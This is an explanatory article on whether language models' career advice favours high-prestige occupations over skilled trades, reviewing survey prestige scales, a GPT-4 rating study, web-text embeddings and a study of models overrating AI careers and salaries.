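# Occupational prestige bias in the career and life advice of language models

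## What occupational prestige is and how it could enter career advice

Occupational prestige is the average standing that people give an occupation in surveys, regardless of who holds the job. Many people now get advice on work and study from language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and this advice may favour high-prestige occupations. Prestige bias means favouring these occupations more than their pay, prospects, costs and fit with the user justify. Most of the concern is about two groups of occupations. The skilled trades, such as plumbing, welding and electrical work, are manual occupations that people learn mainly through apprenticeship or vocational training. Credentialed white-collar work is office and professional work that usually requires a university degree.

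An 18-year-old might tell a chat model that they have just finished school and don't know what to do next. One plausible answer explains how to choose a university subject, compare colleges and pay for them, then mentions at the end that a trade is worth considering if college doesn't appeal. Another asks what the person enjoys and how much debt they would accept, then compares the length, cost and wages of a degree and an apprenticeship. Every sentence in both answers could be true, but the first recommends the degree without giving a reason and offers the trade only to someone who has already turned college down.

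That doesn't make the first answer biased. If most 18-year-olds benefit from a degree, a sensible adviser who knows nothing else about the person might well start by suggesting one. Such a forecast is hard to tell from a status ranking, so it helps to know what the status ranking looks like.

### How sociologists measure prestige

The standard American figures come from the General Social Survey, which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducts with a national sample of adults. *Measuring Occupational Prestige on the 2012 General Social Survey* (Smith and Son, 2014) describes how the ratings were collected. Interviewers gave each respondent 90 cards with a job title on each, to be sorted by "social standing" into nine boxes numbered from 1 at the bottom to 9 at the top. Respondents could move cards afterwards. The 1,001 respondents rated 860 titles in total. Everyone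 rated the same 20 titles, including lawyers, accountants and welders, so these have close to a thousand ratings each. Each of the other 840, including electricians and plumbers, was rated by only one of twelve subgroups and has about 80 ratings.

*Prestige and Socioeconomic Scores for the 2010 Census Codes* (Hout, Smith and Marsden, 2015) converts the average box into a score from 0 to 100 using the formula prestige = 12.5 × (rating − 1). Box 1 becomes 0, box 5 becomes 50 and box 9 becomes 100. The table applies this formula to the rounded averages that Smith and Son published. The scores in the official data file can differ slightly because it groups similar job titles into census categories.

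| Occupation | Average rating (1–9) | Score (0–100) | Raters, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 7.6 | 82.5 | 74 |
| Registered nurse | 6.5 | 68.8 | 87 |
| Lawyer | 6.4 | 67.5 | 1,001 |
| Software developer | 6.0 | 62.5 | 86 |
| Accountant | 5.7 | 58.8 | 1,001 |
| Electrician | 5.2 | 52.5 | 81 |
| Management consultant | 4.9 | 48.8 | 89 |
| Plumber | 4.7 | 46.3 | 74 |
| Loan officer | 4.5 | 43.8 | 83 |
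| Welder | 4.2 | 40.0 | 1,001 |
| Janitor | 3.0 | 25.0 | 1,001 |

The trades sit around the middle of the ladder, well below medicine and law and well above cleaning. They also overlap with office work. Electricians rank slightly above management consultants and clearly above loan officers. Small gaps deserve little weight, because if ratings of a single job typically spread about two boxes around their average, an average from 80 raters is uncertain by about 0.2 of a box. The order of electricians and consultants could easily be reversed. Still, these ratings would not explain why a model steered users away from electrical work and into consulting. A preference for degrees or for offices might explain it, but comparing only "blue-collar" with "white-collar" suggestions can't separate such a preference from a preference for prestige.

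Other countries produce broadly similar rankings. In 1977 the sociologist Donald Treiman built an international scale by averaging prestige evaluations from about 60 countries, as Ganzeboom, Graaf and Treiman recount in *A Standard International Socio-Economic Index of Occupational Status* (1992). The order of occupations looked so similar across places and decades that sociologists began to refer to the "Treiman constant". The order is less stable than that name suggests. Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga, in *Is the “Treiman constant” actually constant?*, compared Spanish ratings from 1991 and 2013. The two rankings correlated at 0.73 across 66 broad groups of occupations, and at only 0.56 across 207 narrower ones. Managers and clerks had fallen, while craft workers and machine operators had risen. Some of the change may have been temporary, because the second survey followed a severe recession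 for which many Spaniards blamed bankers, businessmen and politicians. But a model trained on several decades of text could easily reproduce an older ranking than the one people hold now.

The Spanish surveys also asked people how they believed society rated each occupation, whereas the American one asked respondents for their own view. A person can describe a status order accurately without agreeing with it, and presumably a model can too. Prestige is also different from social value, which is how useful to society people judge an occupation to be. Measuring social value takes a separate question.

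### Why prestige, schooling and pay are hard to pull apart

In 1961 the American sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan published an index that predicts an occupation's prestige from the education and income of the people in it. Hout and colleagues rebuilt the index with modern data. For each of 539 census occupations they took the percentage of workers with at least some college education and the percentage earning $45,000 a year or more. They then fitted an equation to the percentage of prestige ratings that fell in box 5 or higher. In its simplest form the result was:

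predicted % of ratings at 5 or above = 3.0 + 0.43 × (% with some college) + 0.44 × (% earning $45,000 or more)

The two weights are practically equal, and schooling and pay together account for about 70% of the variation in prestige between occupations. Adding an occupation's share of women, Black workers or self-employed workers made no significant difference.

Consider what the equation implies for a well-paid trade. Imagine two occupations in which the same proportion of workers clears $45,000, but 90% of workers have some college in one and only 40% in the other. The equation predicts that the first will get 22 percentage points more of its ratings in the upper boxes. Equal pay, in other words, doesn't buy a trade equal standing. (Whether raters admire schooling itself is another matter. It may stand in for safety, cleanliness or skill, none of which the equation includes.)

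The same numbers make prestige bias hard to detect. A fit of 70% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.84, so an adviser with no notion of social standing who ranked occupations only by their workers' schooling and pay, using the weights above, would produce a list that correlated with prestige at about 0.84. A correlation between a model's suggestions and prestige therefore does little to explain why the model made them. Statistical controls help only partly, because schooling and pay are themselves highly correlated across occupations, as Garcia-Mainar and Montuenga note.

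In a prestige rating, schooling only counts in an occupation's favour. For an 18-year-old deciding what to do, it also has a cost in fees and years without a full wage. An adviser who is forecasting should subtract that cost, but one who is repeating a status order has no reason to, so the cost of schooling helps to tell the two apart. Researchers can estimate this cost in a real case from official labour-market figures and compare a model's advice with those figures.

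### How people already steer the young

Human advisers also tend to favour prestigious occupations, and a language model learns from what humans write. The most quoted recent numbers come from *The Annual Blue Collar Report* (2025) by Jobber, which sells software to small home-service businesses. Jobber commissioned the research firm Conjointly to survey 1,042 Americans aged 18 to 20 and 1,336 parents of people that age. In these surveys, 71% of the young people and 63% of the parents agreed that vocational school carries more stigma than college. Only 7% of parents would prefer their own child to take a trade or vocational programme, although 62% would be proud of a child who became a tradesperson. Among the young respondents, 76% recalled their high school actively promoting a four-year college, compared with 31% for trade school, and only 40% said a counsellor had ever discussed a skilled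 trade as a viable option.

Jobber's stated aim is to "raise the status of the trades", and Axios, in *College is under AI's cloud, but students still choose it*, pointed out that the company has a commercial interest in doing so. The answers also don't explain the 7%. The stigma question was about how vocational school is regarded, and a parent can notice a stigma without acting on it. Jobber blames stigma for the parents' preference, but later attributes young people's college plans to what schools do and don't tell them. Some parents may simply think that a degree pays better. Most parents (73%) believed that a trade entrepreneur has more long-term security than an employee at a big technology company, but that question compared a business owner with an employee, which is not the choice a school-leaver faces.

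Public opinion may be shifting toward the skilled trades. In Canada, the Environics Institute's *Perceptions of trades training gaining traction over university* (2025) suggests that government efforts to promote the trades are having some effect. In the United States, Contractor's *Jobber Report Finds Parents and Gen Z Increasingly Favor Skilled Trades* reports growing support in Jobber's 2026 survey. Jobber surveyed parents of younger children that year, so the results aren't strictly comparable with those from the year before.

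People now turn to chat models for advice as well as to parents and counsellors. A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 68% had asked AI for advice, though not necessarily about careers, as Gault reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives figures for careers. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 6% of those sought personal guidance, meaning that users asked what they themselves should do, and 26% of that group concerned work and careers. That is nearly 10,000 conversations, or about 1.5% of the filtered sample. Many were probably about a job offer or a difficult boss, and Claude's users are not representative of the public,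 so the number of people choosing between a trade and a degree with a model's help remains unknown.

### How a status ranking could get into a model

Developers train a chat model in two broad stages. In the first, the model processes an enormous amount of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. This procedure does not separate facts about occupations from attitudes towards them. If writers congratulate school-leavers on a university place, and mention plumbing mainly as what somebody did after dropping out, a model that predicts their text well will reproduce both habits. It probably also matters that people with degrees write a disproportionate share of what is online. In the second stage, developers tune the model on judgments of quality,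 typically by having people pick the better of two answers to the same request and training the model to give more answers of that kind. A rater who shares the preferences of Jobber's parents might well pick the answer that opens with university, and enough such choices would make it the standard reply.

Some developers use another model for part of this grading. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of invented scenarios, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution, a written statement of how Claude should behave. If a method like this were applied to career advice, the written principles might reward even-handed answers, but the grader was trained to predict the same text as the model it grades and could reintroduce the same ranking of occupations.

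These are possible routes, not evidence that status judgments enter a model's advice through them. The same text also contains wage tables, job advertisements and accounts of what people earned, from which a model could learn to forecast career outcomes quite well. A model can also know how people rank occupations without using that ranking in its advice. When OpenAI's GPT-4 rates occupations for prestige on request, its ratings show what it has learned about human opinion, but not what it would tell an 18-year-old.

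### Three forms of prestige bias

A default recommendation is what a model suggests to a user who has told it nothing about themselves. Prestige bias can show up there if, over many repetitions of the 18-year-old's question, the model suggests high-standing occupations, or the degrees that lead to them, more often than pay, prospects and costs warrant. Counting the suggestions is easy, but it is much harder to say how often a model should suggest an apprenticeship to a stranger. Without such a benchmark, a count can't establish whether a model that favors high-standing occupations is biased.

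Advice that changes with the user's background is a separate problem, which a model could have even if its default recommendations were perfectly balanced. Suppose the model suggests medicine if the 18-year-old mentions that their mother is a surgeon, but a trade if they mention that she cleans offices. Researchers look for this with an audit study, which sends a system requests that differ in only one detail and compares the answers. The requests often use a vignette, a short description of an invented person. The detail that varies may be socioeconomic status, the person's or their family's position by income, education and occupation. Some variation is reasonable, since a family's money affects which courses a student can afford. It becomes prestige bias when the model matches the job's standing to the family's, with grades, interests and finances held equal.

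The last form consists of errors about an occupation's pay or prospects. It can be measured most cleanly because there is a right answer to compare with. Signed error is the estimate minus the true figure, so a model that puts electricians' pay $8,000 too low has a signed error of −$8,000. Errors that scatter in both directions are plain inaccuracy, but if a model consistently underestimates the trades and overestimates the professions, its errors line up with prestige. These errors can do damage even when the model's reasoning is otherwise fair. The 18-year-old who asks for an honest comparison of an apprenticeship and a degree would get a careful comparison based on wrong numbers.

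## GPT-4's prestige ratings of 580 occupations

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, could predict quite accurately how the British public ranks occupations. *A Technological Construction of Society* (Gmyrek, Lutz and Newlands, 2024), a working paper from the United Nations' International Labour Organization, compared GPT-4's ratings of 580 occupations with ratings by 2,429 UK residents. Gmyrek and colleagues (2025) later published the comparison in the *British Journal of Industrial Relations*. They did not ask GPT-4 for career advice, so any conclusion about its advice is an inference from these ratings.

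### How the comparison worked

The list contained 576 occupations, from cardiologist to assassin, and four roles that aren't occupations (unemployed, retiree, student and homemaker). Before the survey, the researchers asked 50 British readers per title to describe what the jobholder does, and replaced any title that ten or more couldn't explain.

In March 2022 the researchers recruited raters through Prolific, a company that finds research participants, which matched the sample to the UK population by age, sex and ethnicity. One group of 1,219 people rated prestige and a separate group of 1,210 rated social value, so that people's views of a job's usefulness could not affect their ratings of its prestige. Respondents rated each title on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers left both terms undefined to avoid steering the answers. Each person rated about 245 titles in a median time of 19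 minutes, or less than five seconds per title, so the ratings are quick impressions. Everyone in a group rated the 130 best-known occupations, and roughly 300 people rated each of the others. Newlands and Lutz (2024) published the human scores separately in *Occupational Prestige and Occupational Social Value in the United Kingdom* and found that the two measures were correlated but distinct.

The researchers' prompt cast GPT-4 as a respondent to a UK survey and told it to answer as an average resident would, allowing for the country's social and demographic diversity. Each request contained one occupation title and asked for a number from 0 to 100 on the first line. In the first round, GPT-4 also had to justify its number on the lines below. The researchers then ran the whole list another 49 times without justifications and averaged each occupation's 50 scores.

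Asking GPT-4 to rate an occupation 50 times is a poor substitute for asking 50 people, because GPT-4 tended to repeat the same few numbers. The standard deviation of its prestige scores ranged from 0 to 8.9 points across occupations, much less than the spread among people's ratings. Repetition makes GPT-4's average reliable, but the average is still one model's guess about what people think. The researchers collected the main scores in June 2023, and a second prestige run that November gave nearly identical results.

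### Where GPT-4 matched the public

GPT-4 gave the occupations an average prestige score of 54.1, compared with 45.9 in the survey of the British public. It also rated their social value higher than the public did, by a wider margin.

| Title | Prestige, people | Prestige, GPT-4 | Social value, people | Social value, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist | 82.0 | 87.8 | 81.5 | 90.1 |
| General practitioner | 78.1 | 85.0 | 83.6 | 91.5 |
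| Lifeguard | 57.3 | 45.3 | 69.2 | 70.0 |
| Chatbot conversation trainer | 33.2 | 54.3 | 28.9 | 60.5 |
| Charity collector | 31.8 | 57.8 | 44.5 | 78.2 |
| Online scammer | 5.0 | 0 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Average of all 580 | 45.9 | 54.1 | 48.9 | 63.5 |

GPT-4's higher ratings may be partly due to the set-up, since people saw ten titles on a page and could compare them, whereas GPT-4 rated each title alone. The overall level of the ratings hardly matters for advice, because adding eight points to every occupation wouldn't steer anyone toward one over another.

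The order of the occupations matters more, and GPT-4's order was close to people's. Its scores correlated with theirs at 0.92 for prestige and 0.89 for social value, where 1 would be a perfect match. Cardiologists, judges and general practitioners were in the top five for prestige on both lists. GPT-4 is very unlikely to have copied people's ratings, because Newlands and Lutz published them only in 2024. But it may have learned from older prestige tables, as Gmyrek and colleagues acknowledge.

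The correlation of 0.92 is higher than the roughly 0.84 that schooling and pay alone would give for American occupations, so GPT-4 probably drew on more than those two facts. The comparison is loose, however, because the countries and rating methods differ. The British list also includes human traffickers, online scammers and assassins, which are easy to place at the bottom, and each easy case raises the correlation.

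GPT-4's ratings usually matched people's a little less closely within single groups of occupations. The correlation for prestige was 0.92 among professionals and 0.89 among both technicians and service and sales workers, but only 0.68 among clerical workers, whose jobs often need no degree. Clerical work also had the lowest correlation for social value, at 0.72. Correlations tend to fall when the ratings within a group lie close together, so the clerical figures may be low because people see little difference between one clerical job and another.

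The skilled trades belong mostly to the international classification's group of craft and related trades workers. The only groups for which the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the public's fell below 0.80 were clerical workers and, for social value, plant and machine operators. The correlation for craft workers was therefore at least 0.80 on both measures, which means GPT-4 ranked the trades relative to one another much as the public does.

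A correlation within the trades shows whether GPT-4 rated, say, electricians above roofers as people do, but not whether it rated the trades as a whole too low. The correlation would be the same if GPT-4 had rated every trade ten points lower. Such a shift would also have little effect on the correlation across all occupations. Suppose the trades make up one title in seven and are near the middle of the prestige scale, and a model agrees perfectly with the public except that it rates every trade half a standard deviation too low. Its overall correlation would still be about 0.98. To test whether GPT-4 undervalued the trades as a whole, one would need to compare the average gap between its ratings and people's for the trades with the gap for other groups.

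Gmyrek and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each score was from its own source's average, then compared GPT-4's results with people's. For prestige, the two differed by more than half a standard deviation on 110 titles, about a fifth of the 580. GPT-4 rated 60 of these higher than people did and 50 lower. Electricians, plumbers and welders aren't among the occupations the paper names as differing by more than a full standard deviation, which rules out a very large error for those jobs but not a moderate one.

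### Digital jobs and lifeguards

Many of the occupations that GPT-4 overrated most were new digital ones. It rated the prestige of data miners and charity collectors more than a standard deviation too high. It did the same for the social value of email marketers, chatbot conversation trainers, chatbot operators and people who make online videos, among others. *Digital avatars for different professions* (Lutz, 2024), a summary for general readers, reports that GPT-4 put the social value of an email marketer at around 60, while people put it at around 28. GPT-4 rated social value almost 15 points too high on average, which accounts for nearly half of that gap, and the rest is specific to the job.

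The researchers don't establish a cause. One plausible explanation is that marketers and technology companies write a great deal about their own fields, mostly in favour of them, and a model trained on the web picks up that view. Electricians publish much less about the importance of their work. If this is right, the same text could also shape what a model tells someone who is considering digital marketing. But nobody has tested this explanation on these data.

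Lifeguards are among the occupations that GPT-4 underrated. People gave them 57.3 for prestige, well above their average for all titles, while GPT-4 gave them 45.3, well below its own average. The two social value scores were almost equal, at 69.2 and 70.0, but GPT-4 scored other occupations so highly that 70.0 amounted to a low ranking. To justify its prestige score, GPT-4 wrote that lifeguarding doesn't typically require "advanced degrees or extensive professional training". Gmyrek and colleagues suggest from such passages that the model might overvalue formal requirements and undervalue the social role that people see in a job.

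If GPT-4 did overweight formal qualifications, that would matter a great deal for the trades, but the evidence is weak. The same justification also mentions that lifeguards are often young, seasonal or part-time, and any of these could explain the low score. The prompt also required the score before the reasons. Because a language model writes its reply from beginning to end, the score was already fixed when GPT-4 gave its reasons, and they may have had little to do with it.

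Other outliers fit the idea badly. GPT-4 rated charity collectors far too high, even though it wrote that they need little education. It also underrated ship's captains by more than a standard deviation, although they need years of training and formal certificates. It's unclear which way a preference for formal requirements would push an electrician's score, because an apprenticeship is long and ends in a recognised qualification. A preference for degrees in particular would be worse for electricians. Two sentences about lifeguards can't establish such a preference. A test for it would check, across the whole list, whether GPT-4's errors grow with the share of workers who hold a degree.

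### Whose ranking it was

To find out whose opinions GPT-4 had captured, Gmyrek and colleagues divided the prestige raters into twelve groups by age, sex and whether they were white. For the 130 best-known occupations, they measured how well GPT-4's scores predicted each group's average ratings. The fit was best for white men and women aged 25 and over, and worst for non-white men of every age and non-white women aged 55 and over.

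Some of this difference is probably statistical. Non-white respondents made up about 23% of the full sample, which implies that their groups averaged fewer than 50 people each in the prestige survey. Averages from small groups are noisy, which makes any prediction fit them less well. But the groups also seem to hold different views. The researchers compared the two extremes, white women and non-white men aged 55 and over. The men gave lower scores to 19 of the 20 occupations that the women rated highest, and higher scores to all 20 that the women rated lowest, so they saw much smaller differences in prestige between these occupations. Only a fifth of the men were born in the UK, and the researchers suggest that migrants may think better of the jobs that newcomers typically find.

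The researchers also tried to correct the mismatch by instructing GPT-4 to answer as a non-white man aged 55 or over. This raised the share of variation that GPT-4's scores explained by only 0.01. The new justifications mentioned the group each time, but the researchers judged that they gave no credible account of why its members might rate jobs differently. So GPT-4 had learned something close to a majority ranking and couldn't produce a different one when asked. A user whose family and friends respect manual work might therefore get advice that reflects the majority's view of it, even after explaining their background.

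### The same ladder in other models and in web text

Other language models can also rank occupations by prestige. In *Developing an occupational prestige scale using Large Language Models*, De Vries, Hill and Ruis (2024) prompted commercial models to build four scales, each measuring a different facet of prestige, and compared them with scales based on human ratings. They concluded that models can produce valid measures, though with important limitations.

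For a companion paper, *What do Large Language Models ‘think’ determines occupational prestige?*, researchers asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to rate the social status of common occupations and give its reasons. The reasons included pay, education and training, social value and authority over others, all familiar from sociology. GPT-4o also cited how visible or famous people in an occupation can become, which sociologists have largely overlooked. These reasons show what the model associates with status, but they may not be what produced its ratings. If fame does affect the ratings, it lowers them for trades such as plumbing, in which hardly anyone becomes famous.

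*The presence of occupational structure in online texts* (Kmetty, Koltai and Rudas, 2020), which predates the era of chat models, helps explain where the ranking comes from. It uses word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an algorithm assigns to words so that words with similar surroundings get similar lists. In embeddings trained on a huge archive of web pages, "senator" is closer to "theatre" than "typist" is, and "typist" is closer to "bowling" than "senator" is.

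The researchers measured the similarity of every pair among 204 occupations and used factor analysis, with no information about status, to find the main dimensions behind those similarities. The strongest dimension in their preferred analysis correlated at 0.71 with an international index based on the education and income of people in each occupation. The dimension and the index ranked 75% of all pairs in the same order, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A second collection of text, mainly from Wikipedia and news sites, gave almost the same result.

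The trades ranked very low, with electricians, plumbers, carpenters, roofers, plasterers and bricklayers all in the bottom 15 of the 204 occupations, alongside waiters and housemaids. Chairpersons, professors and ecologists ranked at the top. Electricians score well above housemaids on the education and income index, and American survey respondents place them near the middle in prestige, so web text seems to place them lower than either measure does.

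A less damning interpretation is that the dimension may partly measure distance from universities and boardrooms instead of social standing. Doctors, dentists and solicitors also came out much lower than the index places them. Kmetty and colleagues think this happens because health workers serve people at every level of society, so their job titles appear in many different contexts. The same could be true of plumbers and electricians.

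Pay didn't emerge as a separate dimension, even when the researchers allowed for more dimensions and found one for gender and one for a particular field of work. This is worrying for career advice because they could easily recover the distinction between learned and manual work from the text, but not the one between well-paid and badly paid work. However, embeddings are much cruder than a language model. They blend everything written about "electrician" into a single list of numbers, whereas a language model can reproduce a specific wage figure from one page. The study does support the first step from text to advice, which is that ordinary web text contains a status order and an algorithm can pick it up without anyone pointing it out.

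### From knowing a ranking to acting on it

Gmyrek and colleagues worry that models could oversell certain occupations to young people who ask for career advice, but their data can't show whether GPT-4 did this. They told the model to answer as an average UK resident because they did not want its "subjective 'personal' beliefs", and GPT-4 tended to say it had none when asked for them. The correlation of 0.92 therefore shows that GPT-4 could report the ranking.

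If a user asks how the average person in Britain would rate a plumber, a good answer is a number close to the survey's. A model could answer that perfectly and still give the number no weight when an 18-year-old asks whether to become a plumber. Good career advice depends on wages, training, physical demands and what the 18-year-old enjoys. The survey number is relevant only if they care how other people see their job, though many do, and an adviser may fairly mention it.

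A poor result wouldn't have shown that GPT-4's advice is free of prestige bias either. A model might rate prestige badly and still suggest university first to every school-leaver, because it is repeating the usual advice.

GPT-4 was instructed to speak for the public, which explains the result where its ratings matched the public's. Its errors are more revealing because they show that something other than public opinion also affected its scores. For illegal occupations, that may have been moral disapproval. People gave pimps a prestige score of 7.7, while GPT-4 gave them 0 in all 50 rounds. It also rated organised crime bosses more than a standard deviation too low, apparently because people grant them a certain standing. In justifying its scores for human traffickers and online scammers, GPT-4 used words such as "reprehensible" and "deplorable", which read like moral condemnation, although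 the question was about public opinion. The high scores for email marketers could also reflect an influence other than public opinion. If so, a tilt towards digital office work might well appear in advice too, but only a study of advice can establish that.

### Newer models

GPT-4 is no longer a current model, and no one seems to have published the same comparison for a model from 2025 or 2026. Newer models probably reproduce the ranking at least as well, since they were trained on more text, including the published survey scores. Whether they still overrate digital jobs is unknown.

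Some recent studies come closer to measuring models' own judgments, although none measures prestige. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) reports a test in which people and two models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, evaluated an invented person in scenarios that involved a butcher, a firefighter or a construction worker. Occupation made no significant difference to people's evaluations, but it accounted for about 66% of the variation in Claude's and 23% in GPT-4o's. The two models also disagreed about which occupation drew the most condemnation. The percentages exaggerate the contrast with people, because a model's repeated answers vary so little that even a small difference between occupations explains much of the variation. Still, the disagreement between the models is a reason not to assume that a model's own judgments match the human average, even if it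 can predict that average well.

Education may count in such judgments as well. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), researchers had 18 models score people from 0 to 100 while varying their education, race, gender, age and citizenship. The ratings are of people, not occupations, so they don't show how the same models would rate an electrician's job.

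*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) is the study closest to a test of which jobs models recommend by default. It examined the occupations that models give to people they invent. It reports that farm, forestry and fishery workers and those in elementary jobs, such as cleaners and labourers, make up 40.2% of employment worldwide. In the social roles that models generated, their share ranged from 0.7% for DeepSeek Chat to 6.4% for InstructGPT, while high-status occupations were heavily over-represented. In books, these workers account for only 1.7% of the occupations mentioned. The gap would be smaller for a British or American user, because the worldwide figure includes hundreds of millions of farmers in poorer countries. These categories also exclude the skilled trades. Still, the result suggests that even a model that doesn't rate manual jobs low may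 seldom mention them unless the user does so first.

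## Open-ended career recommendations and the preference for AI

Nobody appears to have published a count, at least in English, of how often chat models suggest a skilled trade to a user they know nothing about. Such a count would be simple to make. A researcher would ask many models for good careers, in many wordings, and record how many of the suggestions were trades or apprenticeships. The study that comes closest did ask 11 models for good careers, but it recorded only whether artificial intelligence was among the answers. (It usually was.)

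Other audits don't answer the question, for different reasons. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) analysed 10,800 requests to three open-source models and found that 52–80% of the recommendations favoured institutions in the United States and the United Kingdom. It covered universities and their programmes, not the choice between a degree and an apprenticeship. *The Unequal Opportunities of Large Language Models* (2023) examined job suggestions, including trades, but its requests varied the person's nationality and gender, so the answers weren't default recommendations.

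Models sometimes suggest trades unprompted. GOBankingRates' *I Asked ChatGPT What the Best Career Path Is for Current Graduates* reports an answer listing five fields, the third of which was trades such as electrician, plumber and heating technician. For Education Next's *Hey, Claude, Should I Go To College?*, a writer put that question to several chatbots, and ChatGPT listed apprenticeships and trade schools among the alternatives. These two answers can't establish how often ChatGPT suggests trades. FE News' *Why We Need Better Evidence* argues that research on AI in young people's career guidance is lagging behind its use, and there is hardly any research on this particular question.

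### How often models recommend AI

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They wrote 20 questions, five each about careers, study, investment and start-ups, and phrased each one in five ways, which made 100 prompts. The career questions asked for the top five industries, job roles, career paths, professions and types of jobs, typically in wording like "What are the top 5 career paths right now?" For every prompt, they instructed the model to return exactly five items, strongest first, without explanations. No prompt mentioned AI or described the user, so the answers are default recommendations.

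| Type of question | Lists that included AI | Share | Average position of the first AI item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups | 273 of 275 | 99.27% | 1.02 |
| Study | 271 of 275 | 98.55% | 1.07 |
| Careers | 169 of 275 | 61.45% | 1.74 |
| Investment | 114 of 275 | 41.45% | 1.32 |
| All | 827 of 1,100 | 75.18% | 1.23 |

Among the results that concern school-leavers, the one about what to study is the most lopsided. When asked for the best fields, skills or subjects to learn, the models left AI out of only four of 275 lists and nearly always ranked it first. Their answers about careers varied more, and the figure of 61% is quite uncertain (95% confidence interval 46% to 76%) because it is based on only five underlying questions. Across all four types of question, the share of lists that included AI ranged from 57% for IBM's Granite to 86% for Google's Gemma.

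Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because no authoritative standard specifies how often AI should appear in a list of good careers. An adviser in 2026 could have sound reasons to name AI. Every prompt also asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and the researchers cite concurrent work which found that such wording makes models recommend AI more often. A school-leaver who asked for steady work close to home would probably get a different list.

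The set-up also differs from an ordinary chat in ways that could affect the answers. The researchers switched off or minimized the models' step-by-step reasoning wherever the settings allowed, and gave them no web search. The models answered with a bare list of five items, which left no room to ask about interests and money first, as a good adviser would.

The researchers counted a list as including AI if a search found explicit terms such as "machine learning", "prompt engineering" or "AI". A list with AI, nursing and electrical work therefore got the same result as one with AI, law and finance. Including AI also does not necessarily exclude a trade, since the list may have four other places.

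Filling this gap would take little work because the paper includes all 100 prompts. The 25 career prompts, sent to 11 models, produced 1,375 suggestions, which one person could sort by hand in a few days. Some of the prompts would need changing, since in everyday English "professions" suggests law or medicine more than plumbing, and a question about industries might get the answer "construction" but not "electrician".

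### Salary estimates for AI jobs

The researchers next compared the models' salary estimates with official records. US employers who want to hire a foreign worker on an H-1B visa, which is mainly for jobs that require a degree, must first file details of the job with the Department of Labor. Trabelsi and colleagues took filings from fiscal years 2023 to 2025 and had a language model, Qwen3.6-27B, score each job title from 0 to 100 on whether the work was specific to AI, using the title alone. They treated titles scoring 70 or above as AI jobs and those scoring 30 or below as non-AI jobs, and dropped the rest. A human expert classified 200 of the remaining titles without seeing the model's classifications, and agreed with the model on 190.

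The researchers then matched AI jobs with non-AI jobs that had the same fiscal year, occupation code, state, industry and wage level. The wage level is an official four-step scale of experience and skill. This left 1,002 jobs of each kind. All 11 models estimated the yearly salary of every job from its title, occupation, location, industry, year and number of positions. They weren't given the employer's name or the wage.

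For each estimate the researchers calculated the signed error as a percentage:

signed percentage error = 100 × (estimated salary − reported salary) ÷ reported salary

If the filing reports pay of $120,000 and a model estimates $132,000, the error is +10%. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.03% for AI jobs and 3.51% for the matched non-AI jobs, a difference of 7.52 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.24 to 8.81).

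All 11 models overestimated AI jobs by more than the other jobs. The difference was 4.6 points for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 7.4 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 8.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had by far the largest difference, at 18.9 points, and excluding it would lower the average to about 6.4.

Matched jobs can still differ in ways that the filings don't record. To isolate the effect of the title, the researchers took the 495 groups that contained exactly one AI job and one non-AI job and swapped the titles. Each model estimated the salary for both titles with the first job's details, and again for both titles with the second job's details. Within each comparison, nothing changed except the title. The result of interest is a ratio:

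ratio = estimate with the AI title ÷ estimate with the non-AI title

The researchers averaged the logarithms of these ratios, so that a doubling and a halving would cancel out, and converted the average back into a percentage. On average, the AI title raised the estimate by 10.17%. At that rate, a model that estimated $130,000 for a job under its ordinary title would estimate about $143,000 under the AI title.

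In the filings, the AI jobs paid only 2.66% more than the jobs they were paired with. Dividing 1.1017 by 1.0266 gives 1.073, so the models overstated the pay of AI jobs relative to the paired jobs by about 7.3%. Trabelsi and colleagues conclude that the models amplify a real difference in pay.

That conclusion depends on the measure of pay used. The researchers compared the estimates with each job's prevailing wage, an official figure for the usual pay of an occupation in a given area, at a given wage level. Because this figure normally depends on the occupation code and not on the title, a machine-learning engineer and an ordinary software developer with the same code, level and city would usually have the same prevailing wage, even if employers paid the engineer much more. The 2.66% may therefore mostly reflect where in each state the AI jobs were, and may understate what such jobs pay.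 In that case, some of the apparent overestimation would reflect actual market pay. Employers also state the wage they are offering in these filings, and repeating the comparison with that figure would be more convincing.

The title swap still shows that changing the title alone can move a model's estimate by a tenth. It is a little less certain that the mention of AI causes the shift, because the swap replaced the entire title, and one title may also sound more senior or more specialised than the other. Too few pairs of titles differed only by "AI" for a cleaner test.

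### Estimates of how many students graduate

The salary results could come from a general preference for high technology. To test this, Trabelsi and colleagues compared AI with the fields closest to it, such as computer science, information technology and cybersecurity. They used official US records of how many degrees, certificates and other credentials each college programme awarded from 2022 to 2024. They matched 304 yearly records of AI programmes with 304 from these other fields at similar institutions. The models received the previous year's number and estimated the current one.

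In 209 of the 608 records the true number was zero, which rules out an ordinary percentage error. The researchers added one to both numbers instead:

error = log[(1 + estimated number) ÷ (1 + actual number)]

By this measure, the models' estimates for AI programmes were 28.47% too high relative to their estimates for the neighbouring programmes (95% confidence interval 13% to 46%). The gap was 39% against computer science alone, though that comparison used only 84 records, so a general preference for computing can't explain the result.

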